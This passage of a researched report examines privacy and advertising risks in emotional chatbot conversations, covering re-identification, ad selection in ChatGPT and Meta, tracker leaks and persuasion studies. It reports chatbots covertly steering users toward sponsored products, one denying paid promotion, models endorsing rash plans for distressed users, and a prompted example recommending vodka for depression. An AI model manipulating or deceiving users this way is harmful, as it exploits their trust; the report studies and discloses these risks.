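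These traits alone would identify almost nobody. Four countries, two genders and four age brackets make 32 groups, with an average of 33 donors in each. But Lermen and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that postal code, date of birth and gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population. A long chat history can contain details that specific. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, looked for such details in the same donors' 179,057 conversations. They found personal health data in 21.3% of the conversations and rated 3.62% as a high to extreme privacy risk because of things like stigmatized conditions, direct identifiers and precise locations.

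Zaman and Hoque also examined ChatGPT's memory and found that it had saved more than 95% of the entries without users asking. It tended to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnoses, which makes the memory less accurate but more convenient for an attacker. Someone who obtained Ruth's memory entries wouldn't have to search months of chat for the telling details, because the chatbot would already have extracted them.

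Search engines have held comparable data for decades. Zaman and Garimella repeated the test on the Google and YouTube histories of 212 of the Indian donors. ChatGPT logs gave the best results for age, education and voting preference, but search histories were better for gender, religion and income. Chatbot logs thus reveal about as much about these traits as search histories do, and an attacker with both learns more than from either alone.

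### Evidence from emotional conversations

Most of this evidence bears only indirectly on emotional conversations. Alsenani and colleagues used emotional speech performed by actors. The other voice studies used recordings of celebrities and lecturers, among others, and Lermen and colleagues used forum posts and interviews about work. The donated ChatGPT histories are real and include emotional messages, but the researchers didn't report the model's performance on those messages separately. Three studies come closer, but all three infer traits rather than names.

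Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, studied simulated mental health conversations. They drew 240 profiles from a US health survey and had one language model play each person, with instructions to treat personal information as private. A second model played the chatbot. A model that hadn't seen the profiles then tried to infer 21 attributes from each conversation. It found evidence for about nine, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time.

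In 239 of the 240 conversations, the model correctly inferred at least one of six sensitive facts about the person's mental health. That figure sounds worse than it is, because the researchers counted an answer as correct if any of three guesses was right, and one of the six facts was a distress level with only three possible values. Conversations about mental health are also likely to reveal something about it. More interestingly, people with low distress were as exposed as people with serious distress, so a company can't limit the problem to users in crisis.

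The researchers checked how realistic the invented conversations were by comparing them with transcripts of real counselling sessions. Both contained nearly the same amount of personal information, about nine attributes each, but the mix differed. The model found evidence of the speaker's sex in 86% of the real sessions and 25% of the invented ones, and of age in 88% and 47%. Real sessions revealed the severity of depression less often. Age and sex narrow a list of candidates more reliably than mood does. The study may therefore overestimate how much emotional conversations reveal about a person's illness and underestimate how much they help a stranger identify them. People may also talk differently to a counsellor than to a chatbot.

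Researchers have also tried to infer personality from emotional material. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 real chats from 668 ChatGPT users and trained models to sort each user into one of three levels on each of five personality traits. The models beat random guessing in several cases but not all. For extraversion, accuracy in chats about relationships and personal reflection was 44% above the baseline in relative terms, so if the baseline were right a third of the time, the model would be right 48% of the time.

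*AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the predictions were at most 61% accurate and that longer histories gave better results. The researchers consider the risk to any one person small but see major risks if someone uses such inferences for large-scale manipulation. That seems right, because inferences that are often wrong about individuals can still be useful across many people, as an unreliable distress flag can be to an advertiser.

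In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave three language models 555 interviews in which people talked about recent emotional and social experiences. They found clear limits in how well the models could infer the personality scores that the same people had reported. This is compatible with the stronger result from Cögendez and colleagues, who trained their models for the task and had many chats per person, whereas Zhu and colleagues prompted general models with one interview per person. Chatbot companies, like Cögendez and colleagues, have long chat histories. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) points out that a chatbot can also ask questions to draw out information that a fixed text would never contain.

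### What would settle the size of the risk

No study has measured how many people an outsider can identify from real emotional conversations with a chatbot once the names are removed, as a company would do before sharing them. This is partly because researchers would have to collect sensitive information about real people to check the identifications, which creates another privacy risk, according to Wang, Keedy and colleagues. They know of no public dataset that combines real mental health conversations with detailed profiles.

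The experiment is feasible with consenting volunteers and a secure facility. An independent team would receive the redacted conversations and a large list of candidates. The list would include many people who had never taken part and leave out some of the volunteers. The team would report how many people it named correctly and how many wrongly, with separate figures for emotional and ordinary conversations and for short and long histories. A second team would get the voice recordings, and a third would get both the recordings and the conversations, since a transcript can narrow the pool for a voice matcher to search. The voice tests should include people who sound different from their enrolment recordings because they are upset.

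The real-world risk depends on how often anyone tries to identify people, as well as on recall in such an experiment. Suppose a company shares the redacted chats of a million people, and an attacker can identify 5% of them at 90% precision. If the attacker targets everyone, 50,000 people are correctly identified, and the private chats of about another 5,600 are attributed to the wrong person. If the attacker looks for 100 particular people, about five are identified. Laboratory studies can't show which case is more realistic. Breach reports, court records and audits of companies that buy data could help, but they may miss successful attacks because attackers have little reason to disclose them.

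If recall at high precision were well below 1%, even for long emotional histories, it would be reasonable to share redacted conversations with researchers under contract. If it were closer to the 27% that Lermen and colleagues found among the interviewed scientists they tried to identify, regulators should treat the conversations as personal data even if they contain no names. The higher recall is the safer assumption for now, because a company can't take back a dataset once it has published it, and attackers can try again with every new model.

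## How emotional conversations reach advertising systems

An advertiser can profit from Ruth's grief without learning her name. The company that runs her chatbot can choose the advertisements itself, so her messages need not leave its servers. An advertising company's code can run on the chatbot's web page and copy part of the conversation. A firm that owns both a chatbot and a social network can use what she types in the chatbot to decide what she sees on the social network. There is good evidence that conversations reach advertising systems in these ways, but no public evidence that a major chatbot company deliberately chooses advertisements by a user's mood.

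### How ChatGPT selects an advertisement

OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026. It had added eight more countries by mid-August, when it announced another 31 in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026).

Suppose Ruth uses the free plan and asks for a one-person version of her soup recipe. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says the system considers the context and intent of the current conversation, the wording of each ad and of the page it links to, and the advertiser's instructions. If several ads qualify, the system weighs their relevance and the advertisers' bids. At launch, OpenAI promised to put the most relevant ad first and did not mention bids.

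OpenAI hasn't published its ranking formula. Advertising auctions commonly use something like

expected revenue per view = bid per click × estimated probability of a click

If a maker of soup bowls bids $1 per click and the system expects 3% of viewers to click, the advertisement is worth 3 cents per view. If a company that delivers meals for one bids $2 per click and the system expects 2% to click, its advertisement is worth 4 cents per view and wins.

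A system of this kind can respond to emotion without producing an emotion label. If people who write about eating alone late at night click on the meal service more often, the system will learn to show it to them, and many of them will be lonely. A company could therefore end up targeting lonely people even if it offers advertisers no "lonely" category. OpenAI's system selects for "expected relevance and outcomes", and advertisers can now have it aim for purchases instead of clicks. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which features of a conversation go into the estimate.

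Advertisers on ChatGPT use short texts called "context hints" to describe the conversations where they want their ads to appear. Joseph Cox, a reporter at the technology news site 404 Media, tested this by buying two ads (Cox, 2026, *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*). The ads warned users that OpenAI hires people to read chats, and the hint asked for people interested in privacy or current technology. OpenAI tells advertisers that hints guide the matching but are not exact rules. Cox didn't try an emotional hint, so the test doesn't show whether OpenAI would accept one such as "people who have recently lost a partner".

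Advertisers receive only total views and clicks, but they can infer from a click what a visitor may have been discussing. If a mattress company runs one campaign aimed at insomnia and another aimed at moving house, and gives each its own link, visitors who arrive through the first link have probably been discussing sleep. This inference will often be wrong because advertisements are matched only loosely to conversations. SE Ranking, which sells advertisement tracking, found that 14.35% of the advertisements it collected were no closer to the prompt they appeared under than to a random one, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*.

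Advertisers can also upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers and Android advertising identifiers, and OpenAI checks which of them belong to ChatGPT users. Advertisers can leave the email addresses raw or hash them first, which converts each address into a string of characters that is hard to reverse. The same address always produces the same string, so two companies can match their records without exchanging the addresses.

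Cox found that advertisers can target the people on an uploaded list only if it has more than 25,000 entries. They can use a shorter list only to exclude people. An OpenAI spokesperson described a stricter rule, which requires at least 25,000 matched users, and said that being on a list doesn't by itself cause an advertisement to appear. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI deletes the uploaded files after processing, usually within 24 hours. The company didn't answer when Cox asked whether it hashes raw addresses on upload, as Meta does.

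The minimum would stop someone from aiming an advertisement at Ruth alone, but not at 25,000 people who share a trait such as bereavement. A national chain of funeral homes could have that many customers. If it uploaded their addresses, the information that Ruth is bereaved would come from the chain's records rather than from ChatGPT, and the advertisement could appear under an unrelated answer, such as a recipe.

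### When past conversations count

Published accounts differ on whether ChatGPT uses past conversations to choose advertisements, mostly because they describe different regions. In the United States it has done so from the start. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) lists the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with advertisements as factors in the choice. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in August that earlier chats play no part, "at least not yet", but did not name a region.

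That description fits the European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland. According to OpenAI's help page as of October 2026, personalized advertisements are "not initially available" there. Digiday reported that Europeans who consent will get advertisements based on past chats and memory, as the privacy policy provides. But Notebookcheck wrote that there was "nothing to consent to yet" when the European launch began.

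Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, found that OpenAI's European privacy policy gives a separate legal basis for each kind of advertising. Personalized advertising requires consent. For generic advertising, OpenAI relies on "legitimate interest", which doesn't require asking the user. Cornelißen points out that the common claim that OpenAI doesn't use chat histories for advertising is true only of generic advertising.

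| Where, and with which setting | What can influence the advertisement |
|---|---|
| Outside the EEA and Switzerland, personalization on | Current chat, general location, language, past interactions with advertisements; also past chats and memory, unless the user switches them off |
| Outside the EEA and Switzerland, personalization off | Current chat, general location, language |
| EEA and Switzerland, at launch | Current chat, location, time of day, device type |
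| EEA and Switzerland, with consent, once OpenAI offers personalization | Also past chats, account data and records of advertisements viewed |

The exception doesn't cover the United Kingdom, where advertisements launched in August.

Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT saves nearly all of its memories without the user asking. If it has saved that Ruth was recently widowed and personalization is on, that memory could influence the advertisement under her recipe. Temporary Chats, which neither use nor update memory, carry no advertisements.

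### Where advertisements may appear

In January, OpenAI announced a ban on advertisements near health, mental health or politics. In April it loosened the ban and stopped blocking advertisements by default where users ask for medical, legal or financial advice, although it kept blocking them in conversations it considers sensitive. It never corrected the launch announcement, which still excludes "health", while the help page now excludes "personal health". The announcement's exclusion therefore covers a general question about cholesterol tablets, but the help page's does not.

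SE Ranking submitted 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States on 23 July and got an advertisement on about 26% of them, and on 28.7% of those in its healthcare category. The prompts were shopping questions rather than personal confidences, so, as Search Engine Journal cautions, the results don't show that OpenAI broke its own rules.

The current version, OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), dates from 20 November and describes three kinds of conversation in which users are too vulnerable for advertising:

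- Emotional dependence covers unhealthy reliance on ChatGPT, such as exclusive attachment to it or using it in place of human support.
- Mental and personal health covers a sensitive condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend, and significant mental distress in a specific person.
- Personal vulnerability covers grief, loneliness, relationship distress, coercion, unstable housing, urgent legal trouble and serious financial hardship, among other things.

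When deciding whether to allow an advertisement, OpenAI considers whether the sensitive matter is central to the conversation. A passing reference doesn't necessarily rule out an advertisement, and presenting a subject as fiction doesn't automatically allow one. Ruth's message about laying two places at dinner should be free of advertising, but her recipe request should be eligible for it. If she had written "soup for one, since my husband died", either outcome would be consistent with the policy.

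The November text is clearer and supplies some of the definitions Snyder had asked for. OpenAI calls the change a clarification of existing rules. Compared with January, the policy is more explicit about loneliness and grief but more permissive about ordinary medical and financial questions. Someone who asks about personal loans without mentioning unpaid rent may see a loan advertisement, because OpenAI now accepts some approved lenders in the United States.

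OpenAI can also rewrite these rules, and has revised them seven times since March. University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) asks whether voluntary safeguards will hold once advertising becomes central to the business. That concern is about the future, but advertising revenue rose by more than 25% in the weeks after the start of August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is bringing ChatGPT ads to 31 European countries*. The article also notes that OpenAI's privacy claims are unaudited principles.

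### Detecting grief in order to exclude it

The exclusions work only if software can recognize the people they protect, and the November policy makes that harder. January's rule was mostly about topics, so a filter for subjects such as medicine and elections could enforce much of it. November's categories concern the user's own state, so software has to infer whether someone writing about a husband's death is a widow or a novelist, and whether someone spending a quiet evening at home is lonely. Protecting vulnerable users from advertising more carefully therefore requires OpenAI to perform more emotion inference.

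OpenAI is open about estimating ChatGPT users' ages from the topics they discuss, the times of day they use it and how their use changes over time. It doesn't show advertisements to people it believes are under 18, and identifying them this way means analysing adults' conversations and usage too.

If 20,000 out of a million conversations involved grief, a grief detector that caught 90% of them would leave 2,000 open to advertising. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would block ads in 49,000 ordinary conversations. OpenAI could miss fewer grieving people by flagging more conversations, but it would lose revenue on each false alarm. It has published neither error rate, so outsiders can't tell how it weighs missed grief against lost revenue.

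OpenAI has also disclosed little about what happens to the result, though its advertising controls indicate that it keeps some labels for choosing advertisements. Users can open a panel that shows their advertising history and the topics that ChatGPT uses to make advertisements more relevant. At launch, the panel also had an "Interests" tab, with interests that the system saved as people interacted with advertisements, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls*. Deleting this data takes up to 30 days.

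It is unclear whether OpenAI also records why it withholds an advertisement. The company promises to investigate misplaced advertisements and learn from them, which would be difficult without some record of each decision. That record could be a log entry that expires within days or a lasting flag on Ruth's account. OpenAI has stored emotional labels under user identifiers before, in its research with MIT, though for a different purpose.

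A more serious gap is that neither OpenAI's placement policy nor its help page rules out using a conversation closed to advertising to select advertisements shown elsewhere. The placement policy governs where advertisements appear. With personalization on, a conversation about grief on Thursday night could in principle help determine which advertisement appears below a recipe on Friday, although nobody has shown that this happens.

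### Trackers on chatbot websites

Many websites run small programs, supplied by other companies, that record what visitors do. These trackers, also called pixels, help site owners measure traffic and advertising. They usually read the title of the page, such as "Men's running shoes" on a shop's website.

On a chatbot's website, the page title can summarize a private conversation. After Ruth's first message, the service might name the chat "Coping with a husband's death" so she can find it again, and many services put that name in the page title. When she reopens the chat, the tracker records a new page view and sends the title to the tracking company, along with a cookie that identifies her browser. If that company also received her email address when she signed up, it can connect the title to her.

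Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for this on 42 chatbot services in May 2026. They opened free accounts from the eastern United States, accepted all cookies, typed prepared messages and recorded what the browser sent. Titles reached third-party trackers from 21 services, and the user's exact words did so from nine. (These counts treat the ordinary and companion modes of one service, iAsk, separately.)

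The researchers also used a modified browser that logs each step a script takes, so they could see how trackers obtained the text. Most trackers read the page title. Microsoft Clarity, which lets site owners replay a visitor's session, copied a message from the input box before the chat had a title. You.com put the user's message in the web address, so any tracker that read the address received the message. On Writesonic, deleting a conversation sent its title to Google Analytics again.

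Most of this leakage looks accidental, since the trackers behaved as they do on any website, but the leaked data was still personal. Of the 13 general chatbots that leaked conversation titles or messages, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker. In eight cases, the same company received both the email address and the titles or messages. Google and Meta received the most requests containing conversation content.

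Bekos and colleagues' test message about anxiety and poor sleep reached trackers word for word. But they list only one of the seven health services in the study as leaking content: iAsk's companion mode, which offers emotional support and sent Google the title, the message and the email address. As a group, the health services contacted trackers less than the educational or legal ones did. Someone who confides in a general chatbot may be more exposed than someone who uses a dedicated therapy service, although seven services are too few to be sure.

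For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots. Seventeen chatbots shared some information with at least one third party, and three sent Microsoft Clarity both the message and parts of the chatbot's reply. Private modes reduced tracking substantially.

In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues at IMDEA Networks, a Spanish research institute, examined nine leading services. They found that six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps sent conversation data to third parties. This data included web addresses, titles, messages and screenshots.

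A conversation's web address can be as revealing as the conversation itself if anyone who has the address can open the page. In LeakyLM, an earlier report on four services, the institute found that anyone with the address could open conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, by default. ChatGPT sent Google Analytics the titles of free users' conversations even if they had refused cookies, but outsiders couldn't open the conversations. For this reason, ndurner argues in *LeakyLM* that the report's framing is more dramatic than its evidence on ChatGPT and Claude.

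Claude carries no advertisements, but Anthropic exchanges data with advertising companies, as firms do to measure their marketing. For users who accepted optional cookies, LeakyLM found settings for forwarding events to eleven outside services, including the advertising systems of Meta and TikTok. Anthropic had configured these settings to withhold conversation titles. Even when a chatbot carries no advertisements, an advertising company can therefore learn that someone is using it.

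Some of these leaks have stopped. ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers involved before Bekos and colleagues submitted their paper, and TheLawGPT, a legal service, fixed its settings when the researchers reported the problem. The quick repairs suggest that chatbots don't need to send titles to trackers to function.

All three teams measured what data left the browser, but they couldn't see what Google, Meta or Microsoft did with it afterwards. The IMDEA researchers acknowledge that they have no evidence of trackers reading conversations. A leaked title could plausibly lead to a targeted advertisement, because several of these trackers are designed to serve advertisements, but nobody has observed this happening.

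### OpenAI's own tracker

Advertisers can also send data to OpenAI. OpenAI has announced a tracker that companies advertising on ChatGPT can install on their own websites, which lets OpenAI see whether an advertisement led to a purchase. Under its privacy policy of 30 April 2026, OpenAI may receive information from advertisers and other data partners, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*.

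It is less certain what OpenAI can link this information to. In *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, an independent researcher who publishes as Buchodi (2026) traced the mechanism on an Android phone. According to Buchodi, ChatGPT creates a random identifier, ties it to the user's account and stores it in a cookie that lasts a year. When the user later visits an advertiser's website, the browser sends the cookie to OpenAI as soon as the tracker loads. OpenAI could then connect the visit with the account. On Buchodi's phone, 12 commercial websites sent the same identifier.

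The tracker also sends the page's address, without any search terms. Some of the addresses in Buchodi's data still named a medical condition or belonged to a service for people in debt. If Ruth looked at condolence cards on an advertiser's website, OpenAI could learn of it even if she typed nothing into ChatGPT.

These findings come from one researcher, Buchodi, who acknowledges their limits. Only about one ChatGPT session in five produced the token needed to set the cookie. Safari and all iPhone browsers block the cookie, and Buchodi didn't test Chrome on a computer. OpenAI lists the cookie under analytics, so a user who accepts analytics but refuses marketing would apparently still get it. When Buchodi asked two questions about this, OpenAI's support team said it would share the observations internally but answered neither. The tracing shows that OpenAI can link visits to accounts, but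 not that the visits influence which advertisements people see in ChatGPT or that OpenAI combines them with emotional conversations.

### Meta, brokers and voice assistants

Counting third-party trackers misses companies that run both a chatbot and an advertising business. In the test by Jazlan and colleagues, Meta AI and Google's Gemini contacted no third parties, but Meta and Google don't need an outside firm to sell advertising.

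Meta announced in October 2025 that, from 16 December, it would use people's typed and spoken conversations with Meta AI to personalize the posts and advertisements they see on its apps. Someone who chats about hiking might later see an advertisement for boots on Instagram. Meta left out the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea at first. It said that conversations about health, religion, politics and some other sensitive subjects would not influence advertisements. Grief and loneliness were not on that list, so Ruth's message about the dinner table would be protected only if Meta's software classified it as health-related. She would also find it hard to connect an advertisement to her message, because the advertisement would appear in a different app, perhaps days later.

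A 2026 Meta patent covers reading a user's tone, but it is a plan, not a product. In 2018, Amazon patented a way to detect illness or emotion in a voice and suggest something to buy, though there is still no public evidence that Alexa chooses advertisements this way. Such patents show that companies have considered selling to people based on how they sound, which is a reason to ask the companies about it.

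Smaller chatbot makers can use brokers such as Thrad to place advertisements in their chatbots. A broker needs some description of a conversation to match an advertisement to it. The word "recipes" would tell the broker almost nothing about a user, but her last five messages could reveal that she is a widow. What the broker receives depends on how the two companies connect their systems, and users can rarely find out what was sent. A chatbot maker's promise not to share conversations with advertisers would also need to cover the broker.

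The best evidence on voice assistants concerns what people ask for. In 2022 Umar Iqbal and colleagues simulated Amazon Echo owners with different interests, which showed in their requests but not in their tone of voice. Advertisers bid up to 30 times more to reach some of these owners. This suggests that cancelling a table for two could affect the advertisements a person sees. Speaking in a flat voice has no known effect on them.

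### Tests and disclosures that would settle it

Outside researchers could test whether a conversation about grief influences later advertisements. They would open several hundred ChatGPT accounts in the United States with personalization on, then discuss a bereavement on half of them and gardening on the other half. The next day they would request the same soup recipe from every account and compare the advertisements. If grief doubled the share of comfort-food advertisements, for example, from 5% to 10%, the researchers would need about 435 accounts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual significance level.

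Repeating the test with personalization off would show whether past chats were responsible. If the bereaved accounts instead received fewer ads, it would mean that the system retains information about users' grief to protect them.

No outside test can show what a company stores. OpenAI could answer most of the remaining questions by publishing how long it keeps its placement decisions, how often advertisements appear in conversations that its reviewers consider sensitive, and whether excluded conversations are used to compile the list of topics. An auditor with access to the system would have to check the answers, since the company has a financial interest in them.

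Google, Meta and Microsoft hold the records that could show whether anyone used the titles leaked through trackers to choose an advertisement. Users have filed class actions against OpenAI and Perplexity over trackers that allegedly passed on their conversations. If those cases require companies to hand over internal documents, the documents could show whether the titles were used this way.

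## Whether advertising can exploit a user's emotional state

Even if Ruth's grief influenced the advertisement below her soup recipe, that may not have made her more likely to buy. The worry about emotional advertising combines three claims: chatbots can sell things better than ordinary advertisements, they sell more when they tailor the pitch to the person, and they sell still more when they tailor it to the person's mood at that moment. The evidence is fairly strong for the first claim, mixed for the second, and very thin for the third.

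### Selling inside the answer

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to each choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used a search page, while others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly picked a fifth of the books as "sponsored" and promoted them in one of five ways.

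| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy at spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same instructions, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

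Random choice would have produced about 20%. Replacing the search page with a chatbot changed little, and almost all of the effect came from telling the chatbot to persuade. Only 22.3% of the people who used the openly persuasive chatbot without labels reported any bias, although those who did could usually name the right books.

The chatbots promoted sponsored books in large part by presenting the unsponsored ones less favorably, adding caveats or describing them briefly and flatly. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbots did this more. The chatbots rarely made outright false claims.

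Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels did not significantly reduce persuasion. Based on their standard errors, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from a drop of about 12 percentage points to a rise of one, so labels may still have a modest benefit. The labelled group took part in a separate study a few weeks later, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

Participants could swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, and Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots had produced genuine conviction. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) more cautiously reports only that there was no significant decline in that one measure. This caution seems right, because most people in every group preferred a dollar to their book, even though books in the catalogue had an average price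 of $7.40. They can't have cared much which book they got, and steering such a choice is probably easier than persuading a widow to buy a funeral plan.

The comparison was also with a search page rather than a good bookseller. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of any overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. A chatbot's main commercial advantage may be that it can give a competent sales pitch to millions of people at once.

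A company that wanted a conversational agent to exploit a user's emotional state for advertising would not have to work hard. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which most of 23 leading models, after mild prompting from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Users can defend themselves with a short request. The most effective of the four tested cut sponsored recommendations 47-fold on average in ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. But users won't think to make such a request unless they already suspect something.

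### Tailoring to the person

Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that inferred each user's demographics, interests and personality from the conversation and worked suitable products into its answers (*GenAI Advertising*, 2024; published in 2025 as *Ads that Talk Back*). The 179 participants thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality. Some saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones, and some saw answers with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner.

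When the chatbot used GPT-4o, the better of two models, people rated it as more credible and helpful with unlabelled advertisements than without any. Some mistook the promotional links for references. Most people in the advertising groups noticed brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link missed it, and only four clicked on it. More of them questioned the chatbot itself, and one complained that it had denied being paid to advertise.

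Tang and colleagues show that people can overlook personalized advertising. They don't show that personalization made the advertising effective, because no group saw untailored advertisements and the study didn't measure purchases.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested tailoring more directly. The researchers showed 400 people a one-line advertisement for an invented phone, written either for people high in openness, who like new ideas, or for people high in neuroticism, who are prone to worry and negative feelings. A language model wrote half of the lines and humans wrote the rest. People high in openness rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5 after seeing the model's openness ad, compared with 3.69 for everyone else. People high in neuroticism rated theirs at 3.77 after seeing the model's neuroticism ad, compared with 4.15 for everyone else, a difference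 small enough to be chance.

Meguellati and colleagues suggest that anxious people become wary of messages that touch on their anxieties. If so, an advertisement that addresses someone's vulnerability may put them off. However, the study compared different people reading the same line, so perhaps open people just like new phones, whatever the advertisement says. Neuroticism is also a lasting trait, whereas Ruth's grief is three weeks old, so the result may not apply to her. Participants also only said whether they would buy an imaginary phone, without having to spend any money.

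In a second experiment, the same team showed 800 people pairs of complete advertisements, one made with AI and one by humans. People preferred the AI version 59.1% of the time, although it used no information about them. It did best with appeals to authority (63.0%) and had no real advantage with appeals to scarcity, such as "only a few left" (51.5%). People who correctly identified the AI version were less likely to have chosen it, but the researchers asked them to identify it only after they had chosen, so they may have guessed that an advertisement was made with AI because they disliked it.

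Research on other kinds of persuasion is no clearer. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent, but also large studies in which tailoring added little to a strong generic message. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalized appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one of two studies. In both studies, appeals tailored to a different kind of person than the recipient did worse than generic ones.

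That penalty matters for emotional advertising, because emotion labels are often wrong. Suppose a message worded for a lonely person raises sales by g among people who are lonely and lowers them by l among people who aren't. If a share q of the labels is right, the wording pays only when

q·g > (1 − q)·l, that is, q > l / (g + l)

If labels are right 30% of the time, like the distress flags in the earlier example, the gain from a correct label has to be more than 2.3 times the loss from a wrong one. A company can avoid this loss by using the label only to decide when to show an ordinary advertisement. If a takeaway service wrongly concludes that Ruth is lonely, a message about her loneliness may offend her, but an advertisement for noodles at eleven at night probably won't. An unreliable emotion detector may therefore be more profitable for timing advertisements than for choosing what they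 say.

### Tailoring to a mood

Advertisers' interest in mood is older than chatbots. In May 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a leaked document, prepared by Facebook for an advertiser, that described how the company could tell when teenagers felt insecure, stressed or worthless. Facebook called the report misleading, denied offering tools to target people by emotional state, and said it had never used the analysis to target advertisements. The reports contained no evidence that insecure teenagers would have bought more, although the episode is often cited as proof that emotional targeting works.

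The experiment by Wei and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of a momentary state. Twenty-four people in virtual reality headsets had four spoken debates with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of the debates, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. Participants learned about this only halfway through.

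Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the measurements and 2.33 without. Over all four debates, they moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with the measurements and 26% of those without. Once they knew, the gap in perceived persuasiveness shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but the informed debates always came second, so tiredness or practice could have contributed. Even after learning about the sensing, one participant said they couldn't tell what the chatbot was doing with the signals.

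These are large differences for such a small study, and it isn't clear that reading people's feelings caused them. The chatbot with the measurements also had extra instructions. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% of the other chatbot's, so it may have persuaded people by asserting more and asking less. Giving some participants a chatbot with the same instructions and another person's heartbeat data would have separated the two explanations. Wei and colleagues say they didn't test whether the chatbot recognized emotions accurately. It also argued about subjects such as education and social media, and people may respond differently when they're shopping.

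### When distress changes the advice

A user's emotion can also affect the chatbot's answer when no advertiser is involved. In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote three scenarios in which someone is about to make a rash decision. In one, an office worker wants to resign and borrow money to expand a three-month-old online shop that has made a profit in only one month, of about $370.

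The researchers gave these facts to six commercial models in three ways: in one message, over several neutral messages, and over several messages expressing burnout, loneliness or desperation. The neutral messages let them separate the effect of emotion from that of a longer conversation. Another model scored how strongly each reply encouraged the plan, from 0 to 100. Across 324 conversations, the average score was 12.2 for the single message, 18.6 for the longer neutral conversation and 31.5 for the emotional one.

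Emotion raised the score significantly in all six models except Claude Opus 4.8. The largest rise was 22.6 points, in Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, replies to distressed users were still more cautious than encouraging, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 68.1, the main exception. A second scoring model found nearly the same effect. Two human raters ranked a sample of the replies in much the same order, though they scored them about 24 points higher. The main weakness is that the users were scripted and based on only three situations.

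Shin and colleagues' result suggests that a user's distress could help an advertiser who knows nothing about it. If the chatbot becomes more encouraging about the loan because the user sounds desperate, a lender's advertisement below the answer may benefit, even if the advertisement is clearly labelled and the lender had no influence on the answer. Nobody has tested whether this happens. In Shin and colleagues' study, no model had a sponsor and nobody bought anything.

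In *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads*, Erickson (2025) imagines a worse case, in which the advertisement is part of the advice. An invented user tells ChatGPT about symptoms of depression, and successive versions of the reply recommend a refreshing Pepsi, the antidepressant Lexapro, and Grey Goose vodka for a quick boost. Erickson calls the underlying problem the "fake friend dilemma", in which the user believes the chatbot is acting in their interest when it serves other goals.

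ChatGPT produced these replies only because Erickson wrote prompts designed to elicit them. Erickson does not claim that they occur in ordinary use, so the paper does not show how common such advertising is. OpenAI's current placement rules would bar advertisements from a conversation like this one. The example is still useful for showing that the vodka recommendation would be dangerous mainly because the user had come to trust the adviser, a trust that a vodka banner on a website would not have.

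### Hitzig's warning and OpenAI's reply

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned on the day it began testing advertisements. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she doesn't consider advertising wrong in itself. DT Next's *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, a reprint of her New York Times essay, gives her reasons in full.

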